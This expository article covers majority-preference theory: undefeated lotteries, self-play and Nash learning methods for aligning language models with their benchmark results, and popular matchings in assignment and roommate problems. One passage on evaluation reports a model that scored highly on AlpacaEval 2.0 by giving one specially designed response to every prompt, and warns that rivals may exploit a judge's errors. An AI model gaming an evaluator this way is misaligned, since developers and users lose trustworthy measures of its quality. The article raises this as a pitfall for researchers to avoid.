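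An undefeated policy is also guaranteed to be undefeated only when people compare policies from the start, so another policy may defeat it partway through. The weekend policy with memory is undefeated from the start, but after an outdoor Saturday it chooses outdoors on Sunday with probability 2/3, and always choosing outdoors on Sunday would have a win rate of 5/9 against it. After an indoor Saturday, always choosing outdoors on Sunday would have a win rate of 11/18.

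Whatever happened on Saturday, a majority would therefore prefer an outdoor Sunday. Yet when people compare policies before the weekend, one that always provides an outdoor Sunday only ties with the original. After Saturday, people compare weekends that began with the same activity. Beforehand, the weekends they compare may begin with different activities, and those with an extra outdoor Sunday lose some comparisons that the original policy would have won.

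The optimal policy and the undefeated policy can differ even for one person with a consistent reward. Wang and colleagues note that they agree if preferences come from a reward and actions have predictable results. But suppose a safe action always earns a reward of 5, while a risky one earns 6 with probability 60% and nothing otherwise. The safe action is optimal because the risky one averages only 3.6. If the person always prefers the outcome with the higher reward, though, the risky action wins 60% of comparisons, so it is undefeated.

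## Training a model towards an undefeated policy

When a developer can list the responses to a prompt and estimate every majority margin, a linear program finds an undefeated lottery. Nobody can list all the texts a language model might produce, so training has to work with samples. The main approach is to compare the model's own responses with each other and train it to make the winning ones more likely.

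### One round of self-play

Swamy and colleagues call their version of this idea self-play preference optimisation. For a language model, each round has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Compare each pair with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first.
3. Reward each response with its average share against the others.
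4. Update the policy so that responses with higher rewards become more likely, then start again with new samples.

In the exact version of the update, the new probability of each response is proportional to

π_t(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)),

where π_t is the policy in round t, P(y ≻ π_t) is the win rate of y against a draw from that policy, and the step size η controls how far the policy moves. Suppose one response wins all three of its comparisons and another wins one of three. With η = 1, the odds of the first against the second rise by a factor of e^(2/3), or about 1.95.

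A reward model gives each response a fixed score, but in self-play the reward depends on what else the policy produces. This lets the method handle cycles. If a beats b and loses to c, a's reward is high while b is common and falls as c becomes more common. The result still depends on the preference model's accuracy. If its estimates can be off by up to 3 percentage points, a policy that is undefeated according to the model could have a true win rate of only 47% against some rival.

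A game between two policies normally needs two learners. In this game, both sides have the same choices and opposite payoffs, so two learners that start out identical would make identical updates in every round. Swamy and colleagues therefore train only one, which saves memory and avoids the instability of training two models against each other.

The proof works for any no-regret learning rule, one whose average reward over many rounds comes close to that of the best fixed response in hindsight. A policy always has a win rate of one half against itself, so no fixed response can average much more than one half against the policies from all the rounds. That average is the response's win rate against the mixture of those policies, so no policy can have a win rate much above one half against the mixture.

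Suppose there are K possible responses and training starts with equal probability on each. With a suitable η, the update above guarantees that after T rounds no rival's win rate against the mixture exceeds one half by more than √(ln K / (2T)). For three responses, about 5,500 rounds are enough to keep every rival at or below 51%. For texts of up to 1,000 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, the same guarantee takes about 54 million rounds, and each round requires exact win rates. Swamy and colleagues prove faster convergence when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin.

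### Why the latest policy may keep circling

The guarantee covers the mixture of past policies, but the latest policy may be far from undefeated. With Condorcet's three equal groups, the even lottery is undefeated. If the current policy instead gives response a half the time and b and c a quarter each, c has the highest win rate, 54.2%, because it beats a, so the update makes c more common. Once c is common, b starts to gain, and then a does.

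The policy doesn't gradually settle on the even lottery either. The product of the three probabilities is largest when they are equal. An update multiplies each probability by exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)), then divides all three by Z, the average of exp(η P(y ≻ π_t)) under the current policy, so that they add up to one. The three win rates always average one half in this example, so the update multiplies the product by exp(3η/2) / Z³. Since the policy's average win rate against itself is one half, Z is at least exp(η/2), and the product never grows. Unless the policy starts at the even lottery, each update takes it further away by this measure.

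Swamy and colleagues observed this kind of circling with a simulated four-legged robot on a flat surface. They set up the preferences so that each final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre won. During training, the robot's final position moved round in full circles. On average over training, the positions were spread around the circle, as the symmetry of the preferences requires of an undefeated policy. But a robot that always stopped in one place would lose to one that stopped slightly further round.

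Using the mixture means storing every past policy, which requires a lot of storage when the policies are large language models. Averaging their parameters can't replace the mixture, because the policies a network can represent need not form a convex set. The practical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the past policy that performs best on validation data, so the theorem doesn't apply to its output.

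### Pulling the policy towards a reference

Two methods make the latest policy converge by adding a penalty for diverging from a reference policy, usually the model before preference training. Munos and colleagues introduced the first, Nash-MD, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. The second is INPO, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*. Both replace the win rate with a penalised version,

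J(π, π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ·KL(π, ref) + τ·KL(π′, ref),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. This game has exactly one equilibrium policy, π*. In each round, both methods first blend the current policy with the reference:

μ_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · ref(y)^(ητ).

Nash-MD and INPO then multiply each μ_t(y) by exp(η P(y ≻ ν)), where the opponent ν is the blend μ_t in Nash-MD and the current policy π_t in INPO.

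The blending stops the circling. For Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π*, π_t) + 2η².

The first term is a pull towards the equilibrium, in proportion to η, and the second allows for a push away from it, in proportion to η². When the steps are small, the pull outweighs the push. If the steps also shrink at the right rate, the divergence after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). With τ = 0.01, this bound takes about eight million rounds to fall to 0.01, and halving τ quadruples that number.

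INPO has a similar guarantee, provided that no policy during training changes a response's probability by more than a fixed factor from the reference. Its main advantage is that it needs only pairs of responses sampled from the current policy and the winner of each pair. Sampling exactly from the blend is impractical for a language model, and estimating each response's win rate takes many comparisons. For each pair, INPO's squared loss is smallest when the log-odds of the winner against the loser are η/2 higher than under the blend. If a response wins 70% of its comparisons, the loss pushes its log-probability up 70% of the time and down 30% of the time. The net change is 0.2η, which matches the exact update up to a constant shared by all responses.

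*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a convergence guarantee for the latest policy in another Nash learning algorithm. The speed of convergence depends on the structure of the preferences.

### What the penalty costs

The equilibrium π* is undefeated in the penalised game, but it can lose in plain win rate. Since π* is the best reply to itself and J(π*, π*) is one half, J(π*, π′) is at least one half for every rival π′. Rearranging gives

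P(π* ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 + τ·KL(π*, ref) − τ·KL(π′, ref).

Zhang and colleagues note that π* has a win rate of at least one half if the divergence terms are negligible, but the terms may not be negligible. A rival that always gives the same response y has a divergence of −ln ref(y). If the reference gives y with probability e^(−20), about two in a billion, and τ = 0.01, then the last term is 0.2. The formula then guarantees π* a win rate of only 30%, unless π* also diverges from the reference.

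Such a loss can happen. Suppose 65% of people prefer y to every other response, and all the other responses tie with one another, so y is the Condorcet winner. At the equilibrium, each response's probability is proportional to ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ). The win rate of y against π* is 0.15 higher than that of any other response, which multiplies the reference odds of y by e^15. Those odds are only about e^(−20), so π* gives y less than 1% of the time. A rival that always gives y therefore wins about 65% of comparisons against π*.

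For long texts, the bound may guarantee nothing. If the reference gives each of a text's 500 word pieces a probability of about 37%, the whole text has a probability of e^(−500). The bound then allows a shortfall of 5, which is uninformative because a win rate can't be below zero. A rival that varies its wording can diverge much less from the reference. If it samples from the reference and keeps only texts of a certain kind, its divergence depends on how often the reference produces such texts, regardless of their length.

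Vojnović (2026), in *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, calls a lottery ε-maximal if its win rate against every rival is at least 1/2 − ε. If there are finitely many responses and the reference gives each at least probability p, the penalised equilibrium is ε-maximal with ε = τ·ln(1/p). A developer can reduce ε by lowering τ, but this weakens the convergence guarantee. For example, limiting the shortfall from 1/2 to 0.01 against a rival whose divergence from the reference is 500 would require a τ of 0.00002. Nash-MD would then need about 20 billion rounds for its bound on the divergence from the equilibrium to fall to 1.

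Vojnović also studies several models that train on different groups' preferences while observing one another. If they average one another's policies to form both their reference and their opponent, their collective policy, averaged over rounds, is approximately maximal. But a group counts for more if the other models give its model's policy more weight in their averages, or if its model has a weaker penalty, so the collective policy may lose by majority in the combined population.

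Other methods aim for the equilibrium of the game without a penalty. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists several, including self-play with no-regret learning. Another option is to solve the penalised game repeatedly, using each solution as the next reference. If this settles on a policy that gives every response some probability, the policy is its own reference, so by the equilibrium formula, every response must have the same win rate against it. That win rate must be one half, so the policy is undefeated.

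### Experiments with a known answer

With only a few responses, researchers can calculate the undefeated lottery and check whether training finds it. Swamy and colleagues did this with three options and three groups of people. Each group ranked the options consistently, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. The researchers varied the group sizes and compared self-play with training on a reward model that they kept updating. Self-play learned the undefeated lottery almost exactly, while the reward-model method typically ended up always choosing one option.

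The researchers also compared the two methods on simulated control tasks where preferences came from a reward, which should suit a reward model. Self-play learned at least as quickly. When they randomly reversed some of the comparisons, self-play matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others, perhaps because fitting a reward model averages out some of the noise.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested a language model on small sets of colours and found that ordinary RLHF either chose against the majority or settled on an arbitrary colour. They report that training towards a maximal lottery followed the majority's choice, handled cyclic preferences better than RLHF and was more robust to adding an irrelevant colour. These results support the theory for a single prompt with a few possible answers, but the experiments did not include the hardest part of the problem, which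 is the enormous number of possible texts.

### Benchmarks with fixed opponents

For open-ended text, researchers usually measure how often a trained model beats a chosen opponent. Zhang and colleagues started with a fine-tuned version of Llama 3 8B and ran three iterations of INPO. For each prompt they sampled eight responses, used a preference model to find the best and the worst in a knock-out tournament of eleven comparisons, and trained on that pair. They compared INPO with two other methods: iterative DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, and SPPO, a self-play method that estimates win rates. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results:

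| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 prompts, against GPT-4 Turbo) | Arena-Hard (500 prompts, against GPT-4-0314) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% |

The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers. INPO did best on both benchmarks, but it still lost to both opponents by the judge's standards. However, a model with eight billion parameters may be unable to match those opponents under any training method.

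The experiment also departs from the theory, because INPO's loss reproduces the exact update only if the pairs are ordinary samples from the current policy, and the experiment used the best and worst of eight samples. The settings correspond to η = 200 and τ of about 0.0017. With steps that large, INPO's bound on the divergence from equilibrium is above 320,000 after every iteration, so it gives no useful guarantee. Removing the penalty lowered the scores slightly, to 41.6% and 36.5%, so the penalty seemed to help in practice, even though it weakens the guarantee against rivals.

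Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, report a newer test of this approach, though they ran it in 2024. They reimplemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization, a method whose exact version has a guarantee for the mixture of past policies. GPT-4o rated five of the model's responses and one of its own from 0 to 6, and the model trained on pairs with clearly different ratings. After three iterations, Llama 3.1 8B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o had risen from 31.7% to 45.3%, compared with 37.0% for DPO on a fixed dataset.

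Tsai and colleagues state that the exact version's guarantees don't apply to the practical version. GPT-4o gives each response a single rating, so its preferences among the six responses to a prompt can't form a cycle, and the experiment hardly tests the cyclic case that Nash methods are meant for. The evaluation also used a temperature close to zero, which makes a model give nearly the same response every time. Even if training had produced the right lottery, the evaluation would have removed most of its randomness. GPT-4o was the teacher, the judge and one of the opponents, and each result comes from a single training run.

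Progress against one opponent did not always carry over to another. Between the second and third iterations, Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 13.6% to 18.4%. Against an older GPT-4 model, it fell from 38.7% to 38.2%, a drop small enough to be noise.

*S-SPPO* (2026), another self-play method, keeps the model version with the highest average win rate after each iteration. As with Borda scores for responses, that version may still lose to another version.

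### Comparisons among trained models

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* comes closer to a test of whether a policy is undefeated, because it compares 14 summarization models with one another, using a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to judge every pair. One Nash-MD model beat all 13 others, which made it the Condorcet winner among the 14. Its win rate was 98.2% against the starting model, 59.8% against a model trained with ordinary RLHF, 59.2% against plain self-play and 53.0% against its closest rival, another Nash-MD model. However, nobody had trained any of the other models to beat it.

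The same table shows that a strong rival can be hard to find. One model was trained specifically to beat the starting model and won 94.3% of their comparisons, but each of the 12 other trained models beat the starting model more often. This may be partly because the judge was not the preference model used in training, or because all the Nash methods shared the same settings.

In Stackelberg learning, Pásztor and colleagues turn the game into a sequence in which a Leader gives a response, and a Follower sees it and tries to give a better one. Without a penalty, the Leader gains nothing from randomising, because the Follower always sees the outcome. The Leader should choose the response that does best against its strongest rival. In the earlier example, 40%, 35% and 25% of people put a, b and c first, and these are also the responses' lowest shares in any contest. The Leader therefore always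 gives a, and the Follower answers with c. If an undefeated response exists, the Leader gives one. Otherwise its policy is defeated, as a is by c here.

Pásztor and colleagues tested language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The Follower consistently beat models trained with RLHF and Nash learning, while the Leader performed about as well as the Nash model. The Follower could also improve responses from models it had not trained with. But a win for the Follower doesn't prove that the other policy is defeated in the ordinary sense, because the Follower sees the response it has to beat and a rival normally can't. If even the best possible Follower can't beat a policy more than half of the time, no other rival can, so that policy is undefeated.

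### A test against a trained rival

None of these benchmark results comes from a rival trained to beat the finished model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) is a closer precedent. It studies matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose one of two sides. One player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so predictable players do badly. For each prompt, the study used half of a model's replies to choose the opponent's best action and the other half to measure how much the opponent gained.

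Without a random-number tool, the six models let the opponent gain between 15.9% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 56.2% (Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) over its equilibrium payoff. With one, the gains ranged from −1.5% to 13.7%, and for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna they were not clearly different from zero. The study doesn't involve human preferences, but its method would work for them.

A developer could freeze the finished policy, with the same sampling settings users will have, and train rivals against it. Because the opponent no longer changes, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward for a response is its win rate against samples from the frozen policy. The rivals should start from several different models and have little or no divergence penalty, so they can find responses the reference policy rarely gives.

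In a second search, the developer could take one prompt at a time, collect many candidate responses from different models, and estimate each response's win rate against the frozen policy. As with the linear program, the developer would not need to consider randomised rivals.

The developer should then choose the strongest rival and test it on new prompts with human judges. If the same preference model judged both the search and the final test, the rival might win by exploiting that model's errors. Tsai and colleagues cite the extreme case of a model that scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 by giving the same specially designed response to every prompt. If the rival wins at least 53.9% of 1,000 independent human judgements, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the policy is defeated.

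If the rival doesn't win, a stronger one may still exist. The developer can test the search on policies with known weaknesses, such as one that always gives the same response from a confirmed majority cycle. If the search can't find the response that beats this policy, its failure to beat the trained model is only weak evidence that the model is undefeated.

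## Assignments and pairings: when a popular matching exists

Some problems have too many options to check one by one, but enough structure to determine whether any option is undefeated. The best-studied examples are matching problems, in which a policy assigns items to people or pairs people up, and the people it affects vote on the result.

### An election over every possible matching

Suppose ten employees each need one of ten offices. There are 3,628,800 possible assignments, and with twenty employees and twenty offices there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. We can treat each assignment as a candidate in an election and the employees as the voters. Employees care only about their own office, so when comparing two assignments, they vote for the one that gives them the office they prefer and abstain if both give them the same office.

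An assignment is popular if it never loses a majority vote against another assignment. Brandt, Chen and colleagues point out in *Majoritarian Assignment Rules* (2026) that a popular assignment is a weak Condorcet winner, meaning an undefeated option. The definition also covers policies that pair people with one another, where each person votes based on their own partner. The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors introduced the idea in 1975.

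As with majority margins, abstentions don't count. In a company of 100, an alternative that moves three people therefore wins if two of them gain and one loses. *The Popular Dimension of Matchings* (Connor, Langevin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a rule from research on Condorcet winners that counts indifferent voters as supporters of the current option. Under that rule, the alternative would fail because it would need 51 votes.

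Economists and computer scientists developed the theory of these elections for problems such as housing, job placement and room sharing. They start from people's rankings, while researchers in preference learning infer preferences from comparisons. But the two fields define an undefeated option in the same way, and the same theorem guarantees an undefeated lottery in each.

### Three people who want the same things

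If everyone ranks the responses to a prompt the same way, the top response is a Condorcet winner. When people compete for items, the same agreement can prevent a popular matching from existing, because only one person can have the best item.

If three people all rank three items A, B, C from best to worst, no assignment is popular, because every assignment loses a vote to another. When each person has an item, giving A to the person who had B, B to the person who had C, and C to the person who had A makes two people better off and one worse off, so the new assignment wins by two votes to one. Making the same change twice more restores the original assignment, so the three assignments form a majority cycle. When someone has no item, at least one item is free, and an assignment that gives it to that person wins without opposition.

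*Popular Matchings*, by Abraham, Irving and colleagues, uses this example to introduce the problem. The rotation wins by a larger margin as the group grows. Among ten people who rank ten items identically, it wins by nine votes to one.

### Favourites and fallbacks

Abraham and colleagues found a simple condition that holds exactly when a popular assignment exists. Suppose nobody ranks two items equally. People may leave unacceptable items off their lists, and they prefer any listed item to getting nothing.

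Call the item at the top of a person's list their favourite. Their fallback is the best item on their list that is nobody's favourite. If the list contains no such item, their fallback is to go without. An assignment is popular exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Somebody gets every item that is at least one person's favourite.
- Everybody gets either their favourite or their fallback.

These conditions are enough to ensure that no alternative can win a vote against the assignment. Anyone who would gain from an alternative must currently have their fallback. Since the fallback is their best option that is nobody's favourite, the item they gain must be somebody's favourite. Another person already has that item, and it must be that person's own favourite, because nobody's fallback is anybody's favourite. That person would lose it and so votes against the change. People who gain take different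 items, so each creates a different opponent, and there are at least as many votes against the change as for it.

Both conditions are also necessary, because a small change defeats any assignment that breaks either one. If somebody's favourite item is unassigned, giving it to them harms no one. If its holder prefers another item, we can give it to somebody who ranks it first and move the holder to their own favourite. Two people gain, and at most one loses. Every favourite must therefore go to somebody who ranks it first. This means nobody can receive an item that they rank between their favourite and their fallback, because all such items are other people's favourites.

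In the remaining case, someone has something worse than their fallback. If the fallback is free, they can take it. If another person has it, they can still take it while that person moves up to their own favourite, and again two people gain while at most one loses.

### Running the test

The theorem leaves each person with only two possibilities, which makes the search much easier. Abraham and colleagues' method treats going without as a private item that only one person can take, and then works as follows:

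1. Cross out everything on each person's list except their favourite and fallback.
2. If only one person can still take some item, give it to them and remove both. Repeat until there is no such item.
3. Discard the items that nobody can take. If fewer items than people remain, there is no popular assignment.
4. Otherwise, exactly two people can take each remaining item, so the people and items form closed loops. Go round each loop and give each person the next item.
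5. If anybody's favourite is still free, give it to a person who ranks it first.

Here is the paper's example with six people and six items, relettered.

| Person | Ranking | Favourite | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A | none |
| 2 | A, E, D | A | E |
| 3 | B, A, C | B | none |
| 4 | B, C, F | B | F |
| 5 | B, F, D | B | F |
| 6 | C, B, E | C | E |

Only person 6 can take C, so they get it. Then only person 2 can take E, and after they do, only person 1 can take A. Person 3 gets nothing. Persons 4 and 5 can each take either B or F, so we can give B to person 4 and F to person 5. The favourites A, B and C are all taken, and the assignment is popular.

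Everyone could get something on their list if persons 1 to 6 received A, D, C, B, F and E, respectively. But this assignment loses to the popular one by two votes to one, because persons 2 and 6 do better under the popular assignment and only person 3 does worse. A popular assignment can therefore leave someone with nothing even when everyone could have received an acceptable item.

A popular assignment can stop existing when one person becomes willing to accept more options. Suppose that person 3 would also accept F as a last choice, so their fallback changes from nothing to F. The method again gives C to person 6, E to person 2 and A to person 1, but persons 3, 4 and 5 now have only B and F between them, so no popular assignment exists. A majority would now replace the previous solution, because person 3 can take F from person 5, who then takes B from person 4.

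The method's running time is proportional to the number of people and items plus the total length of the lists, so it is practical even for very large problems, where comparing all possible assignments would take too long. When a popular assignment exists, the group can also reach one by voting. Ruangwises and Itoh (2018), in *Unpopularity Factor in the Marriage and Roommates Problems*, credit Abraham and Kavitha with proving that this takes at most two majority votes from any starting assignment.

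If people may rank items equally, a popular assignment must meet similar conditions. It must give as many people as possible one of their top items. Everyone else must get one of the best items on their list that can be left over when top items are assigned this way. Abraham and colleagues' algorithm tests whether such an assignment exists in time proportional to √n · m, where n is the number of people and items and m is the total length of the lists.

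### How many items are enough

Abraham and colleagues also measured how often random rankings allow a popular assignment. They generated 1,000 cases for each setting, with ten people and ten items. A popular assignment existed in 55.6% of cases when everyone ranked all ten items without ties, and in 98.6% when each person listed only two items. Ties also helped, raising the share for complete lists to 89% when each entry had a 40% chance of tying with the one before it.

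For large groups, the answer depends sharply on how many items there are per person. Ruangwises and Itoh (2016), in *Random Popular Matchings with Incomplete Preference Lists*, describe a result by Mahdian for people who rank all the items in random order without ties. Let α be the number of items divided by the number of people. The threshold is the solution of

x² = e^(1/x),

which is about 1.42. As the group grows, the probability of a popular assignment approaches one if α is above the threshold and zero if it is below. With 10,000 people, for example, 15,000 items would probably be enough and 13,000 would probably not.

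The threshold comes from how people compete for favourites and fallbacks. If each item is drawn as a dot and each person as a line from their favourite to their fallback, a popular assignment must give each line one of its two dots. This is impossible if some connected cluster contains more than one loop, because the cluster then has more lines than dots. Mahdian proved that a popular assignment exists whenever there is no such cluster.

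With 1.42 items per person, each item is the favourite of an average of about 0.70 people. About half of the items are nobody's favourite, and each of these is the fallback of about 1.42 people on average. A typical person therefore shares their favourite with about 0.70 others, each of whom shares a fallback with about 1.42 more, and the product of these two numbers is almost exactly one. With more items per person, the product falls below one and chains of competing people soon end, while with fewer items the chains keep growing and merge into a large cluster with many loops.

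Ruangwises and Itoh extend the result to people who each list only k items. With lists of three or fewer, a popular assignment probably exists in any large group that has at least one item per person. For longer lists, solving their equation gives a threshold of about 1.24 items per person when people list four items and 1.34 when they list five. Short lists help because more people have getting no item as their fallback, and they don't have to compete for that.

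All these thresholds assume that tastes are independent and evenly spread. If people agree about which items are best, extra items may not help. For example, three people with identical rankings share one favourite and one fallback, so they have no popular assignment with three or more items.

### When both sides vote

In other matching problems, both sides have preferences. Suppose workers rank firms, firms rank workers, and each firm can hire one worker. Both sides vote, and everybody prefers an acceptable partner to having none. If all rankings are strict, a popular matching always exists.

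The proof uses a different concept, stability. A matching is stable if it has no blocking pair, meaning a worker and a firm that are not matched to each other but would both prefer to be.

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 how to find a stable matching. Each worker applies to their favourite firm. Each firm provisionally keeps the best acceptable applicant it has had so far and rejects the rest, who apply to the next firm on their lists. The process ends when no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. If a worker prefers some firm to their final job, that firm has either rejected them for somebody better or finds them unacceptable, so the two can't form a blocking pair.

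Gärdenfors proved that every stable matching is popular. Let M be a stable matching and M′ any alternative. If M′ pairs two people who aren't paired in M, they can't both prefer M′, because they would then be a blocking pair for M. Since rankings are strict, at least one of them votes for M, which cancels any vote for M′ from the other. Anyone matched in M but not in M′ also votes for M. Everyone else abstains, so M′ can't get more votes than M.

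The same proof shows that no popular matching is smaller than a stable matching M. If a matching M′ has fewer pairs than M, at least one person who has a partner in M has none in M′. That person votes for M, and no vote for M′ cancels this one, so M′ loses to M.

A popular matching can be larger than a stable one, however. Suppose there are two workers and two firms:

- Worker 1 accepts only firm A, and worker 2 prefers A to B.
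- Firm A prefers worker 2 to worker 1, and firm B accepts only worker 2.

The only stable matching puts worker 2 with A and leaves worker 1 and B alone. An alternative puts worker 1 with A and worker 2 with B, so everyone has a partner. Worker 2 and A vote for the stable matching, and worker 1 and B vote for the alternative, so the two tie. The alternative beats every matching except the stable one, so it is also popular.

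A popular matching is dominant if it also beats every larger matching. Faenza, Kavitha and colleagues (2018), in *Popular Matchings and Limits to Tractability*, note that dominant matchings always exist in two-sided markets with strict rankings, that no popular matching is larger, and that a simple algorithm finds one in linear time. But popular matchings with other properties can be hard to find. For instance, deciding whether there is one that is neither stable nor dominant is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

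People may also change their minds or report their preferences inaccurately. *Robust Popular Matchings* (Bullinger, Csáji and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with four workers and four firms in which two matchings are popular, one of them stable. When one worker swaps two neighbouring firms in their ranking, the matching that was stable stops being popular and only the other remains so. A polynomial-time algorithm can determine whether any matching is popular both before and after one person's ranking changes, but the problem is NP-complete if two people on the same side change theirs.

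### What ties change

Gärdenfors's proof depends on strict rankings. If one member of a new pair prefers the change and the other is indifferent, the pair adds one net vote for the alternative matching.

For example, suppose three workers all rank three firms in the same order and the firms are indifferent among the workers. The rotation from the three-item example still helps two workers and harms one while the firms abstain, so every complete matching loses by two votes to one. An incomplete matching leaves at least one worker and one firm unmatched, and both would vote to be paired. So no matching is popular, though every complete matching is stable in the sense that no worker and firm would both strictly gain by pairing up.

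Deciding whether a popular matching exists is NP-hard when both sides' preferences may include ties. Ruangwises and Itoh, in their work on the marriage and roommates problems, credit this result to Biró and colleagues. Abraham and colleagues' method avoids this difficulty when only one side has preferences, even if those preferences include ties.

Equal voting power matters too, because the two votes in a new pair cancel only if they have the same weight. Connor and colleagues show that when some people's votes count for more than others', a popular matching may not exist even if all the rankings are strict.

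### Roommates

When students share rooms in pairs, any student can be paired with any other. A stable matching is still popular, because Gärdenfors's argument doesn't use the division into two sides. But a stable matching may not exist. Suppose three students, 1, 2 and 3, must share one room for two. Student 1 prefers 2 to 3, student 2 prefers 3 to 1, and student 3 prefers 1 to 2. Whichever two share the room, one of them would rather be with the student left out. Switching to that pair wins by two votes to one, so no matching is stable or popular.

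With four students, a popular matching can exist without a stable one. Cseh and Kavitha (2018), in *Popular Matchings in Complete Graphs*, give these rankings, relettered here:

| Student | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | X | Y | Z |
| X | Y | Z | W |
| Y | Z | X | W |
| Z | X | Y | W |

The four students can fill the two rooms in three ways. Each matching has a blocking pair, because W's roommate would rather be with one of the other two students, who would also prefer the switch. In the matching WX and YZ, for example, X and Z are a blocking pair. But if X and Z move in together, W and Y have to share and are both worse off, so the vote between the two matchings is a 2–2 tie. The matching WX and YZ beats WZ and XY by three votes to one, so it is popular. The matching WY and XZ is also popular, because it ties with both of the others.

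When everyone ranks everyone else, a popular matching can be unstable only if the number of students is even. If the number is odd, any matching leaves at least one student without a roommate. When a blocking pair consists of two students who both have roommates, those two can move in together, and the student who was alone can join one of the roommates they leave behind. Three students gain and at most two lose. If the student who was alone belongs to the blocking pair, two students gain and at most one loses. Either way, more students gain than lose, so a popular matching must be stable. An algorithm that Robert Irving published in 1985 finds a stable matching or shows that none exists, so in the odd case it also determines whether a popular matching exists.

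Cseh and Kavitha prove that deciding whether a popular matching exists is NP-hard for an even number of students with complete strict rankings. They start from a logic puzzle, known to be hard, in which one must decide whether variables in given groups of three can be set to true or false so that every group contains exactly one true variable. They show how to turn any such puzzle into rankings of possible roommates that allow a popular matching exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast test for popular matchings would also solve the puzzle quickly. They know of no other natural graph problem that becomes hard when the number of participants changes from odd to even.

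The problem is also NP-hard when students may leave some of the others off their lists, as Gupta, Misra and colleagues (2018) prove in *Popular Matching in Roommates Setting is NP-hard* and Kavitha (2018) proves in *The Popular Roommates problem*. Kavitha adds that deciding whether a dominant matching exists is NP-hard even when there is a stable matching.

In all these cases, it is still easy to check whether a particular matching is popular. Cseh and Kavitha's test looks for chains in which existing pairs alternate with possible new ones, leaving out new pairs in which both people would be worse off. A matching is popular unless one of these chains forms a loop containing a blocking pair, contains two separate blocking pairs, or contains a blocking pair and ends at somebody with no partner. A developer can therefore verify that a proposed matching is undefeated, even if finding one might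 take too long.

Simpler preferences can guarantee that a popular matching exists. In *Popularity on the Roommate Diversity Problem*, Itoh (2022) studies students of two types who care only about the mix of types in their room. In a room for two, each student prefers a roommate of their own type, prefers one of the other type, or is indifferent. Every student is therefore either satisfied or not, and the margin between two matchings is the difference in the number of satisfied students. A matching that satisfies the most students can't lose, so a popular matching always exists, and standard methods find one in polynomial time.

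### Lotteries over matchings

A policy can also choose a matching at random. A mixed popular matching is a maximal lottery over matchings, so it doesn't lose to any other lottery in expected votes. Because the number of possible matchings is finite, von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a mixed popular matching exists, with or without ties, in one-sided, two-sided and roommate problems.

For the three people who all rank A, B, C, we can draw one of the three assignments in the cycle with equal probability, so each person gets each item one third of the time. Under any fixed assignment of all three items, the person with A does better than in the lottery two thirds of the time and never does worse, so their expected vote is two thirds against the lottery. The person with C has an expected vote of two thirds for the lottery, and the person with B has an expected vote of zero. These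 votes sum to zero, so the lottery ties with every complete assignment. For the three students competing for one room, an even lottery over the three possible pairs is undefeated in the same way.

This guarantee applies to expected votes on the matchings drawn, not to votes on the lotteries themselves. Suppose a rival lottery always gives C to person 3 and tosses a coin to assign A and B to persons 1 and 2. If people vote on the lotteries themselves, the rival wins by two votes to one, because persons 1 and 2 prefer to avoid any chance of getting the worst item. In expected votes on the matchings drawn, however, persons 1 and 2 each contribute one third of a vote for the rival and person 3 contributes two thirds of a vote against it, so the lotteries tie.

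Each person votes only on their own item, so the expected margin depends only on how likely each person is to get each item. For ten people and ten items, a table of these probabilities has 100 entries, whereas listing a probability for every matching would take 3,628,800. Finding the strongest rival to a given table is a maximum-weight matching problem, which computers solve efficiently. A linear program can therefore find an undefeated table, and a classical theorem guarantees that some lottery over matchings produces it.

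Bullinger and colleagues credit Kavitha and others with efficient methods of this kind, which also work in the roommate setting. There, an undefeated lottery always exists, and a computer can find one in polynomial time even when deciding whether a fixed popular matching exists is NP-hard.

The second advantage disappears when rooms hold more people. Itoh proves that, with two types of student and rooms of any size, no method can compute a mixed popular outcome in polynomial time unless P = NP. The result holds even if each student only approves or disapproves of each mix of types. If some arrangement satisfies everyone, it defeats any lottery that could leave somebody dissatisfied. An undefeated lottery must then draw only arrangements that satisfy everyone, so finding the lottery means finding such an arrangement, which can be hard.

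### What the majority results contain

Brandt and colleagues study the full pattern of majority results when n people strictly rank n items. With four or more people, over 99% of the possible patterns fit only one set of rankings, so the majority results almost always determine every person's ranking. In ordinary elections, by contrast, many different sets of rankings can produce the same majority results.

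When two assignments differ only in that persons 1 and 2 swap items A and B, a tied vote means that one person gained and the other lost, so they agree about which item is better. If one assignment wins by two votes to none, it gives each of them the item they prefer, which reveals both preferences. Further comparisons reveal the remaining preferences, except when everybody ranks one block of items above another. For example, the majority results are the same whether three people all rank the items A, B, C, all rank them B, C, A or all rank them C, A, B.

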